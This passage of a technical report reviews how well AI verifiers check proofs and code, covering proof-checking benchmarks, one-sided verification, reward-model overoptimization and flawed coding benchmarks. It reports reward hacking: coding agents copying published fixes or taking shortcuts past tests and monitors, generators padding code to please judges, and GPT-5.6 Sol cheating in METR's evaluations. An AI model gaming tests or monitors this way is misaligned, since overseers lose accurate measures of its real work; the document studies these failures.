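| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 17.8 | 49.0 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 95.2 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

Every model was better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the best provers but rejected only 38% of the flawed proofs, about the same as gpt-oss-120b, which could prove almost nothing at qualifying-exam level. By the Bayes calculation used earlier, the odds that a proof is valid rise by a factor of 3.0 when GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts it, but by a factor of only 1.6 when Claude Opus 4.8 does.

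### Why strong provers reject good proofs

Kong and colleagues compared how well models write and check proofs on the same mathematics, using 31 qualifying-exam problems that appear in both halves of the benchmark, with 91 proofs to judge. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' performance as provers and as verifiers, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

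Models' ability to write proofs correlated strongly with how often they rejected flawed proofs (0.784) but only weakly with their balanced F1 (0.214), because stronger provers also tended to reject more valid proofs, which lowers balanced F1. GPT-5.5-xhigh proved 62% of the matched problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview proved 37%, but their balanced F1 scores were almost equal, at 58.0% and 58.5%. Gemini accepted 99% of the valid proofs but failed to reject many of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected many more of the flawed proofs but accepted only 53% of the valid ones.

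Across all 888 proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid ones and accepted 112 flawed ones. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of the 95 mistaken rejections to excessive strictness, because the model treated a customary omission, an equivalent wording or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a small open model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones.

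*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the same kind of mistake in a verifier that had to justify every step of a proof separately. The verifier rejected all the flawed proofs in a small, hand-picked set but failed to verify three valid ones, because the underlying model did not recognize that specialists in the field take certain properties for granted.

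Strictness alone could produce a strong correlation between proving ability and rejecting flawed proofs, since a model that rejects more of everything will catch more of them. The sum TPR + TNR − 100, on which guessing scores zero, helps separate strictness from skill. On all 888 proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh scores 52, Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b each score 34, and GPT-5.2 scores 32. So GPT-5.5-xhigh is better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones, as well as stricter. But GPT-5.2 is no better at this than gpt-oss-120b, even though it is a far stronger prover.

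The correlations are based on 11 entries, two of which are the same model at different settings. With so few entries, unrelated rankings would show a correlation stronger than about 0.6, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. The correlation between proving and rejecting flawed proofs is stronger than that. The correlation between proving and balanced F1 is so imprecise that the true relationship could be moderate or absent.

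### Mistakes that models make and mistakes that they miss

GPT-5.5-xhigh most often failed to prove a statement because it misread the problem or tried to prove the wrong thing, for instance by looking for a counterexample to a true statement. This happened in 44% of its 94 failures. Another 28% were reasoning errors, and only 2% were structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. Intern-S2-Preview-35B failed in the middle of a proof more often than GPT-5.5-xhigh did, with reasoning errors making up 46% of its failures and structural errors 10%.

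However, when GPT-5.5-xhigh judged proofs, 88% of the flawed ones it accepted had errors of reasoning or structure. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model may avoid an error in its own proofs but miss the same error in someone else's.

The figures are only weak evidence that GPT-5.5-xhigh is especially bad at catching these two kinds of error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B is a much weaker prover, yet 84% of the flawed proofs it accepted had errors of the same kinds, which suggests that such errors are simply common in the 888 proofs. To show a particular weakness, researchers would need to know what share of each kind of error GPT-5.5-xhigh catches.

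### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

The benchmark also includes two generations of models from one developer, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5-xhigh. The newer model proved 48.9% of the qualifying-exam statements, up from 26.7%, and its verification score (balanced F1 with reasons) was 64.9%, up from 57.7%. One way to compare gains from different starting points is by the share of the remaining distance to 100% that each covered. Proving gained 22.2 of a possible 73.3 points, or 30%, while verification gained 7.2 of 42.3, or 17%.

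On these figures, verification improved at a little over half the rate of proving. But the result depends on which scores and which setting of GPT-5.5 are compared:

| Share of GPT-5.2's shortfall removed | By GPT-5.5-high | By GPT-5.5-xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Proving, qualifying-exam level | 26% | 30% |
| Proving, undergraduate level | 1% | 24% |
| Verification, with reasons | 14% | 17% |
| Verification, verdict only | 30% | 30% |

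Verification kept pace with proving if only the verdict counts, but fell behind if the reasons also count. This is partly because GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected more flawed proofs than GPT-5.2 but gave slightly worse reasons, so the average credit for a correct rejection fell from 0.78 to 0.75. That drop might not matter to a journal that only wants to filter out bad submissions, but it would matter to an author who has to repair the proof.

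Longer reasoning also helped proving more than checking. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from "high" to "xhigh" increased its undergraduate proving score by 11 points but didn't change its verdict-only score. It is unclear which setting is fairer to compare with GPT-5.2. Kong and colleagues ran models at their highest reasoning effort unless they specified otherwise, but they don't name GPT-5.2's setting in their results. If GPT-5.2 is compared with GPT-5.5-high, undergraduate proving hardly improved, so verification improved faster.

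The sample is also small, with only 45 qualifying-exam problems, so the 22-point rise in proving means ten more problems solved. Chance in the selection of problems would typically shift either model's score by about 7 points, and sometimes by twice that. An automatic verifier, rather than a human, marked the proofs for the proving scores, so its mistakes affect the comparison.

### Training a verifier on expert marks

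Kong and colleagues built that verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B. They tested each stage on 94 expert-marked proofs that they had kept out of the training, scoring only the verdicts:

| Stage | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Trained with rewards for correct verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Trained with rewards for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
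| With additional expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| With eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The team first trained the verifier with reinforcement learning. Rewarding it for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts worked better than rewarding verdicts alone, perhaps because a model can reach a correct verdict by luck. The team then added proofs that were especially hard to judge, bringing the total to about 2,000 expert-marked proofs. Most of the new proofs were flawed, so the verifier learned to reject too many.

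The largest improvement came from correcting this imbalance. The team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 check the repairs. This added about 1,200 correct proofs to the training data and raised balanced F1 by almost 13 points.

The last stage is "pessimistic" verification, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. The verifier judges each proof eight times and rejects it if any of the judgments is negative. If the judgments were independent, this would catch almost every flawed proof but accept only about a fifth of the valid ones. Instead, it raised the share of flawed proofs rejected (TNR) by 8 points and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted (TPR) by only 2. The verifier must therefore repeat most of its verdicts, right or wrong, from one pass to the next, which limits how much extra passes can help.

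When the finished verifier accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is valid rise by a factor of 5.3, compared with 3.2 for GPT-5.5-xhigh on the same proofs. The original Intern-S2-Preview-35B could prove only 17% of the qualifying-exam statements, so a model can become a better judge of proofs than the strongest prover without first becoming a strong prover.

That lead may be smaller in other settings. The 94 proofs were new to the verifier, but it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. It is also given a reference solution when it checks a proof, which the models in the main test did not have. Because GPT-5.5 approved some of the repaired proofs, the verifier may have learned to favour arguments that GPT-5.5 tends to approve, including GPT-5.5's own.

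The verifier's mistakes could also have distorted the proving scores. If it makes mistakes as often on the qualifying-exam proofs as on these 94, GPT-5.2 actually proved about 18% of the statements and GPT-5.5-xhigh about 53%. The gap between them would then be wider than reported, and verification would have fallen further behind. But the team chose the 94 proofs because they were hard to judge, so the verifier probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary ones.

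Expert marks are expensive, so researchers have looked for other sources of training labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels beat verifiers trained on an older set of human labels on four of five benchmarks, and did not need Lean after training. However, the two sets contain different material, so some of the improvement may come from training on proofs rather than better labels. The flawed examples also came from one family of models, Claude, so they may cover a narrow range of errors.

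### How much better prompts can do

Training may not always be necessary. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models judged proofs of olympiad problems, which are hard competition problems for school students. Human experts had graded all the proofs.

The smaller models were at most about 10 percentage points behind the large ones in balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The lowest score among the smaller models was 76.6%, for Qwen3.5-35B, while the best large model scored 87.7%. Nearly all of the gap arose because the smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13 percentage points on average. They were also less consistent when judging the same proof three times.

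Naik and colleagues found two common reasons for these mistakes. Sometimes the verifier repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and judged it correct. At other times it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument, then accepted the proof as if the proof had included that argument.

One of their remedies is a prompt that uses this habit by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The team used an AI coding agent to search for more such prompts, and found 12 that together let gpt-oss-120b catch nearly all of the 140 errors in a development set. But used individually, the prompts led the model to reject up to 37% of correct proofs.

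The team therefore searched for a combination of prompts that balanced both kinds of mistake. The combination it found uses 12 judgments, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight are favourable. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team tuned the combination only on gpt-oss-120b, but it improved all four open models.

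The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because they had 12 calls and the large models had one. Prompts affect large models too. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points, mainly by making it reject correct proofs. That drop exceeds any difference between models in the study, so a researcher who tests each new model with a single prompt could easily mistake the prompt's effect for a change in ability.

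By contrast, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) says that reliable checking of open-ended proofs requires the strongest models. Its benchmark was limited to problems with known final answers so that gpt-oss-120b could check the proofs. The need for the strongest models was a premise of this design rather than a result, but it may hold for harder mathematics. On AdvancedMathBench, gpt-oss-120b with a standard prompt rejected only 39% of flawed proofs, and nobody has shown that the 12-call combination works at that level.

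### Grading instead of passing or failing

A grader who gives partial credit must also decide how serious each error is. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues studied this in October 2026 in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points. Human experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

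The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a grade four points off counts sixteen times as much as a grade one point off. Two human experts reached 0.76. Of the study's 20 models, 14 graded these solutions, and all 14 scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached only 0.53, because it had to work out both how to solve the problem and how many marks each part was worth.

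These results look worse than those of Naik and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A model that correctly rejects a proof can still give it 5 points when it deserves 2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, gave 1.4 points too many on average with the standard prompt and a majority of 16 votes. People also designed these errors to be subtle, whereas the proofs in the other study contained mistakes models had made on their own.

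A better method also improved grading. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade and then judge how fair each argument was, spending more attempts on the grades that looked most promising. Agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't be used on a new theorem.

There is less evidence about newer models. *SnapJudge* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from machine-learning papers withdrawn from a conference. Given one proof that reviewers had criticised and one they had called correct, the model rated the criticised proof as worse 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only 30 proofs and assumed the reviewers were right.

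### One-sided verification

Balanced F1 gives equal weight to rejecting a valid proof and accepting an invalid one, which makes little sense when valid proofs are rare. If one of a model's 100 attempts at an open problem is right, rejecting it loses the discovery, while accepting a wrong one means an expert spends some time reading it. Experts already have little time for this reading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 were unverified at release.

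Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore propose a different goal: reject as many flawed solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of valid ones, such as 5%. They also calculate how much reading remains. If a share p of all candidates is valid, then

candidates to read per valid solution found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR).

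One way to address such a limit is to ask a model for many verdicts on a solution and reject it only if enough of them are negative. Requiring more negative verdicts means rejecting fewer valid solutions but accepting more flawed ones, and Nie and colleagues found that collecting additional verdicts soon stopped helping.

Their system, OSVerify, relies on the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. It works in these steps:

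1. A model called the proposer splits the solution into two parts, then splits those again where useful.
2. It searches the whole solution and each part for possible errors, keeping the full text in view.
3. A second role, the validator, examines each proposed error 16 times and says whether it is imaginary, minor or substantial.
4. The system rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" verdicts for any one error reaches the threshold.

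Nie and colleagues used weak models to simulate problems beyond a verifier's ability. The table shows the share of flawed solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could reject at most 5% of valid ones. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition-level problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research-level ones.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting with 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
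| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Suppose one in 100 candidate proofs of research-level results is valid. With no verifier, an expert would read 100 candidates for each valid one. At the FirstProof-Eval rates, and with exactly 5% of valid solutions lost, the expert would read 68 with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 with the trained validator. That is much less reading, but the expert would still spend nearly all of the time on flawed proofs.

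OSVerify also uses more computation than a single judgment, so Nie and colleagues compared it with voting on FirstProof-Eval, giving both the same amount of computation. OSVerify rejected more flawed solutions than voting at every amount they tested. With the trained validator, it matched the untrained version's 58% using about a quarter of the computation. The generating model was the same in all of these comparisons, so all of the improvement came from changes to verification.

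Nie and colleagues chose each threshold to meet the 5% limit using the same valid solutions on which they then measured the results. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions, so the limit allows just one wrong rejection. A user would have to set the threshold in advance on other problems, and might wrongly reject more than 5% of valid solutions.

With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in real research. Nie and colleagues report that it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined and that experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived correction. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-open problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in it, but OSVerify found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers selected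 these cases themselves, and readers can't tell from a list of confirmed errors how many false alarms to expect for each real one.

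## Why does a verifier stop working as the generator improves?

A fixed verifier can become less useful in both selection and training, but for different reasons. In selection, a system generates many candidates and keeps one that the verifier approves. A longer search finds more correct answers, but also more wrong ones that the verifier accepts. In training, the generator changes and can learn to get bad answers approved, which is called reward hacking.

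### Searching until the verifier accepts

Suppose a generator fixes a hard bug in the online shop only 1% of the time, and the shop's tests pass 95% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 patches, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The tests pass 95 of the correct patches and 495 of the wrong ones. If the shop generates patches until one passes, that patch has only a 16% chance of being correct (95 out of 590).

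Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a search with a limited number of tries. Write p for the generator's accuracy, a = TPR × p for the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s for the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system generates N candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones, then

chance of ending with a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

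The second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate approaches but never exceeds the first factor, a / s, which is the precision. In the example, the success rate is 7% with ten tries and 16% with a hundred, and it is no higher with a million. With a perfect verifier, a hundred tries would succeed 63% of the time.

If the generator is right 10% of the time instead of 1%, the same tests pass 950 correct patches and 450 wrong ones out of 10,000, so 68% of accepted patches are correct. With a fixed verifier, a better generator therefore makes accepted patches more reliable unless its mistakes become much harder to spot. Here, the tests would have to pass 55% of the wrong patches, up from 5%, before accepted patches were as unreliable as the weaker generator's.

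The formula describes a single problem, on which an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct however long the search took. Across many problems, however, accepted answers from longer searches are less reliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this in an early experiment on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. They used each exercise's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted fractional numbers to whole ones. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

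On HumanEval, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Easy exercises yielded a correct program within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard exercises, where a wrong program was more likely to be the first to pass. Stroebl and colleagues then scored each correct program as 1 and each accepted wrong program as −4. For four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even when computation was not counted against the score. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

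### When a stronger generator's mistakes pass more often

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and measured how often wrong ones passed the original HumanEval tests. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate rose with the model's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Stroebl and colleagues' earlier finding that weaker models produce more false positives is compatible with Iyengar's, because the two measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues counted wrong programs as a share of those that passed, while Iyengar counted passing programs as a share of those that were wrong. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of exercises and a strong one 85%, and the tests never reject a correct program. If wrong programs pass at the rates Iyengar found for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared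 with 95% of the strong model's. The strong model's passing programs are more reliable because it writes far fewer wrong ones. But a pass is much weaker evidence for the strong model, since it multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only about 3, compared with 67 for the weak model.

Some of this decline may be easy to repair when the verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on mathematics answers from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from the larger model more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. Iyengar then adjusted the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and the difference disappeared. The reward models had been giving the larger model higher scores overall,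 whether its answers were right or wrong. Two generators from one family are too few to show that this adjustment always works. A test suite has no passing score to adjust, so repairing it means writing better tests.

Asking more judges may not help either, because they often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's recorded verdicts from eight model judges on competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. A majority vote over nine verdicts accepted slightly more correct answers than a single verdict, but also more wrong ones, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting accepted fewer wrong answers and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points. With enough candidates to choose from, voting helps if it raises the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong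 ones.

### Choosing the highest score

In best-of-N selection, the system keeps the candidate with the highest score instead of the first that passes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives a formula for how good that candidate will be on average. Write ρ for the correlation between the verifier's scores and true quality. Then

expected quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × (expected highest of N standard normal draws) ≈ ρ × √(2 ln N).

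The result is in standard deviations above the generator's average. The formula assumes that candidates are independent and that their scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, so the relationship between score and quality is the same for the highest scores as for ordinary ones. The square-root approximation is accurate only for very large N.

With ten patches to choose from, a perfect verifier would on average pick one 1.54 standard deviations better than the generator's typical patch. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 would gain half as much and need about 570 patches to match the perfect verifier's result with ten. The formula doesn't include the generator's average quality, so a better generator still produces a better final patch if ρ and the spread in quality stay the same. If the better generator's remaining mistakes are harder to detect, ρ falls, and so does the gain from choosing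 among patches.

In this model, searching harder always helps, though by less and less, but in an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* it eventually made results worse. The candidates were tiny arithmetic programs, and each program's true score was the share of eight test inputs it got right. A learned verifier judged each program by its length and by which operations appeared next to each other, without running it. When the system selected programs by running them, the average true score rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When it used the learned verifier, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell back to 0.10 by 2,048, while the verifier's own scores for its choices kept rising.

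The normal distribution doesn't account for this failure, where the highest-scoring candidates are mostly ones the verifier has wrongly scored highly. The failure doesn't always happen, since in a larger programming language the true score levelled off instead of falling.

The correlation ρ was also a poor guide to a verifier's usefulness. In the larger language, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what a perfect verifier would have, while some model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% on other programming tasks because they ranked the best candidates well. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the chance that the chosen answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, so a verifier that is good on average can be a bad choice for a long search.

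### Training on the verifier's scores

Using a verifier to select among outputs doesn't change the generator, but reinforcement learning can train the generator to repeat mistakes that the verifier accepts. If the shop's coding agent gets a reward whenever the tests pass, it may learn to pass them without fixing anything.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to imitate its preferences, then optimised a generator to score highly on them. The true score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

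They described the curves with two formulas. Write d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator's outputs have moved from where they started, and R for the improvement in the true score. Then

best-of-N selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early benefit and β describes how quickly the harm sets in, and both values differ by method. For best-of-N selection, the true score peaks at d = α / (2β). The team fitted this formula to searches of up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its prediction for searches of up to 60,000. The peak was higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons.

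Gao and colleagues also tested whether a stronger generator exploits a proxy sooner. They optimised two generators, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger one gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. The amount of optimisation mattered more than the generator's size. However, both generators were small by present standards and only wrote text. A coding agent that can run commands and search for information has many more ways to earn a reward it doesn't deserve.

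The data needed to improve a proxy can grow very quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the divergence allowed. Once log M is the smaller of the two, optimising harder brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy. Doubling the gain would then require roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons, so a thousand would have to become a trillion.

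The proof assumes that the proxy learns nothing from comparisons about answers it has not seen, which is too pessimistic for a real reward model. But the formula also fitted experiments in which proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model. If it holds more widely, collecting more preferences of the same kind is a very expensive way to keep a verifier useful through longer training.

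### Four verifiers for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) argues that Alibaba's own coding agents have the same problem, because checking a solution reliably has become harder than producing one. A verifier can only approximate what a person wants, because people often don't know their full requirements until they see a result that violates them.

The team judges verifiers by three properties. Scalability means the cost of checking a training run's many attempts is low enough to be practical. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intention the verifier captures. Robustness means its results stay reliable on unusual inputs and when a generator is trained to pass it. The team says most verifiers have only two of these properties. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the intention, model judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit,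 and expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale.

The team used test suites to check code repairs. It built training tasks from real changes to open-source projects and kept only tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. Some of these tests still checked behaviour that the task description never mentioned, and some passed only if the solution repeated a spelling mistake from the original code. A model judge that could explore the project filtered out many of the tasks with such tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

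Better tests could not stop the agent from finding a published solution. This happened in about 4% of attempts on the training tasks. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so training would reward the behaviour. The team therefore added a monitor that examined the record of each attempt and reduced the reward if the agent had taken a known shortcut. Between rounds of training, a model reviewed recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

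The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
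| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitor lowered the agent's test score by almost 8 points, but raised it by 20 points if solutions that triggered the monitor don't count. An ordinary benchmark would therefore have ranked the agent that relied more on shortcuts higher.

The figures probably understate how many shortcuts remained, because "clean" solutions are those that did not trigger the monitor, and the agent had trained to avoid triggering it. Any solution whose shortcut is missing from the monitor's list counts as clean. An independent review of a sample of clean solutions would show how much of the 20-point gain is real.

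Tests can't check whether a web page's layout looks right or its animation runs smoothly. The team first used static judges, which are models that read the code, look at screenshots and score each page against a checklist. These judges ranked eight models much as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When the team used static judges as the reward, the generator learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. The team then built an interactive judge that clicks and types in the page and scores a recording of the session. With this judge, code length stayed about the same and the generator did better on new tasks.

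Users can also serve as verifiers, since they know best whether an agent did what they wanted. One team collected about 125,000 working sessions between its company's software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the engineers' messages showed dissatisfaction and 3.5% showed approval, because satisfied engineers mostly moved on to their next request. Training on this feedback raised the success rate on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. However, a Qwen model labelled the messages, so the reward reflected the model's interpretation of what users thought.

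The last of the four verifiers, an agent that inspects and runs code, judged complete software projects written from a description. It sometimes read the code without running it, repaired a bug before judging the project, or excused a failed test. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four candidates from 58% to 67%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 60%. Training on projects the verifier approved worked slightly better than training on the same number chosen at random (23.5% against 21.6% on a test of building projects). Training on all the projects, about twice as many, reached 24.8% but took longer.

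### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the generator improves, so developers must keep improving the verifier too. Its experiments support part of this conclusion. When the agent trained on code repair, the share of clean solutions fell sharply late in training without the monitor but not with it, even though the test pass rate could still be high without the monitor.

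But the team kept adding shortcuts to the monitor's list during training, so the experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor at all. It didn't test a fixed monitor, which might have worked nearly as well or might have failed once the agent found new shortcuts. The team leaves the joint development of generators and agent judges to future work.

The interactive web judge is a partial counterexample. The team doesn't describe updating it during training, yet it didn't lead to longer code as the static judges did. A longer run might have exposed other weaknesses, but the result suggests that a verifier that checks what a program does can stay useful for longer than one that judges how the code looks.

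The evidence is better for updating learned reward models. In a small experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, training against a frozen reward model reduced the true score, measured by running the generated programs, by 90%. When the reward model kept learning from actual results on a tenth of the outputs, the true score ended up six times as high as with the frozen one. Updating the reward model with the same number of verdicts from a model judge worked less well.

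The team also makes more theoretical arguments. It cites Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial behaviour. This rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove that a particular program behaves correctly, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens as generators improve. The team also compares its proposal to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The success of these networks shows that a generator and a verifier can improve together, but not that a fixed verifier must fail.

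The claim is probably right for verifiers that check only part of what their designers intended, provided that the generator can find the unchecked part and training rewards it for doing so. It is less convincing as a universal rule, because a proof checker is also a fixed verifier, and none of these experiments shows a generator learning to get an invalid proof accepted.

### The same fault in benchmarks

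Benchmarks also use fixed verifiers, and faults in those verifiers can distort measurements of how fast generators improve. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses tests to check whether a model has solved each of its 500 problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, once estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed.

In February 2026, OpenAI argued that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the strongest models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, before counting any flaws in the other 362. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark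 "Flawed".

Tests that reject correct solutions become a bigger problem as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining failures. A model that has seen the original fix may also reproduce a detail that is required by the tests but missing from the problem description, so a higher score may reflect memorization rather than better programming.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked open-source maintainers whether they would accept patches written by AI agents between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written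 code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Many rejections were for code that didn't work properly, rather than for poor style.

The tests missed problems that a maintainer would catch, but the agents may still be capable of writing acceptable patches. They had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would. A summary on the developer site daily.dev adds that patches may have improved more slowly by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests, though the evidence for this is weaker. If so, the benchmark has overstated both how good generation is and how fast it is improving.

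METR ran into a more extreme version of the problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. R&D World gives the results of three ways of scoring those attempts:

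| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out those attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks, and the 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

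The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how METR treated the cheating. The estimates also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as success under all three rules.

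## How fast has planning improved when the rules and goal are written down?

SWE-bench's tests miss some faults because nobody wrote down everything a patch must do. Formal planning tasks largely avoid this problem because they specify the goal and every rule in advance, so a program can check a proposed plan against all of them. These tasks give the clearest measurements of how fast planning has improved, but only for problems that somebody has already described completely.

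### A delivery written as a planning task

Suppose the online shop has a van at its depot, a parcel at its warehouse and a customer in the next town. One road joins the depot to the warehouse, and another joins the warehouse to the town. A formal description of this delivery has four parts:

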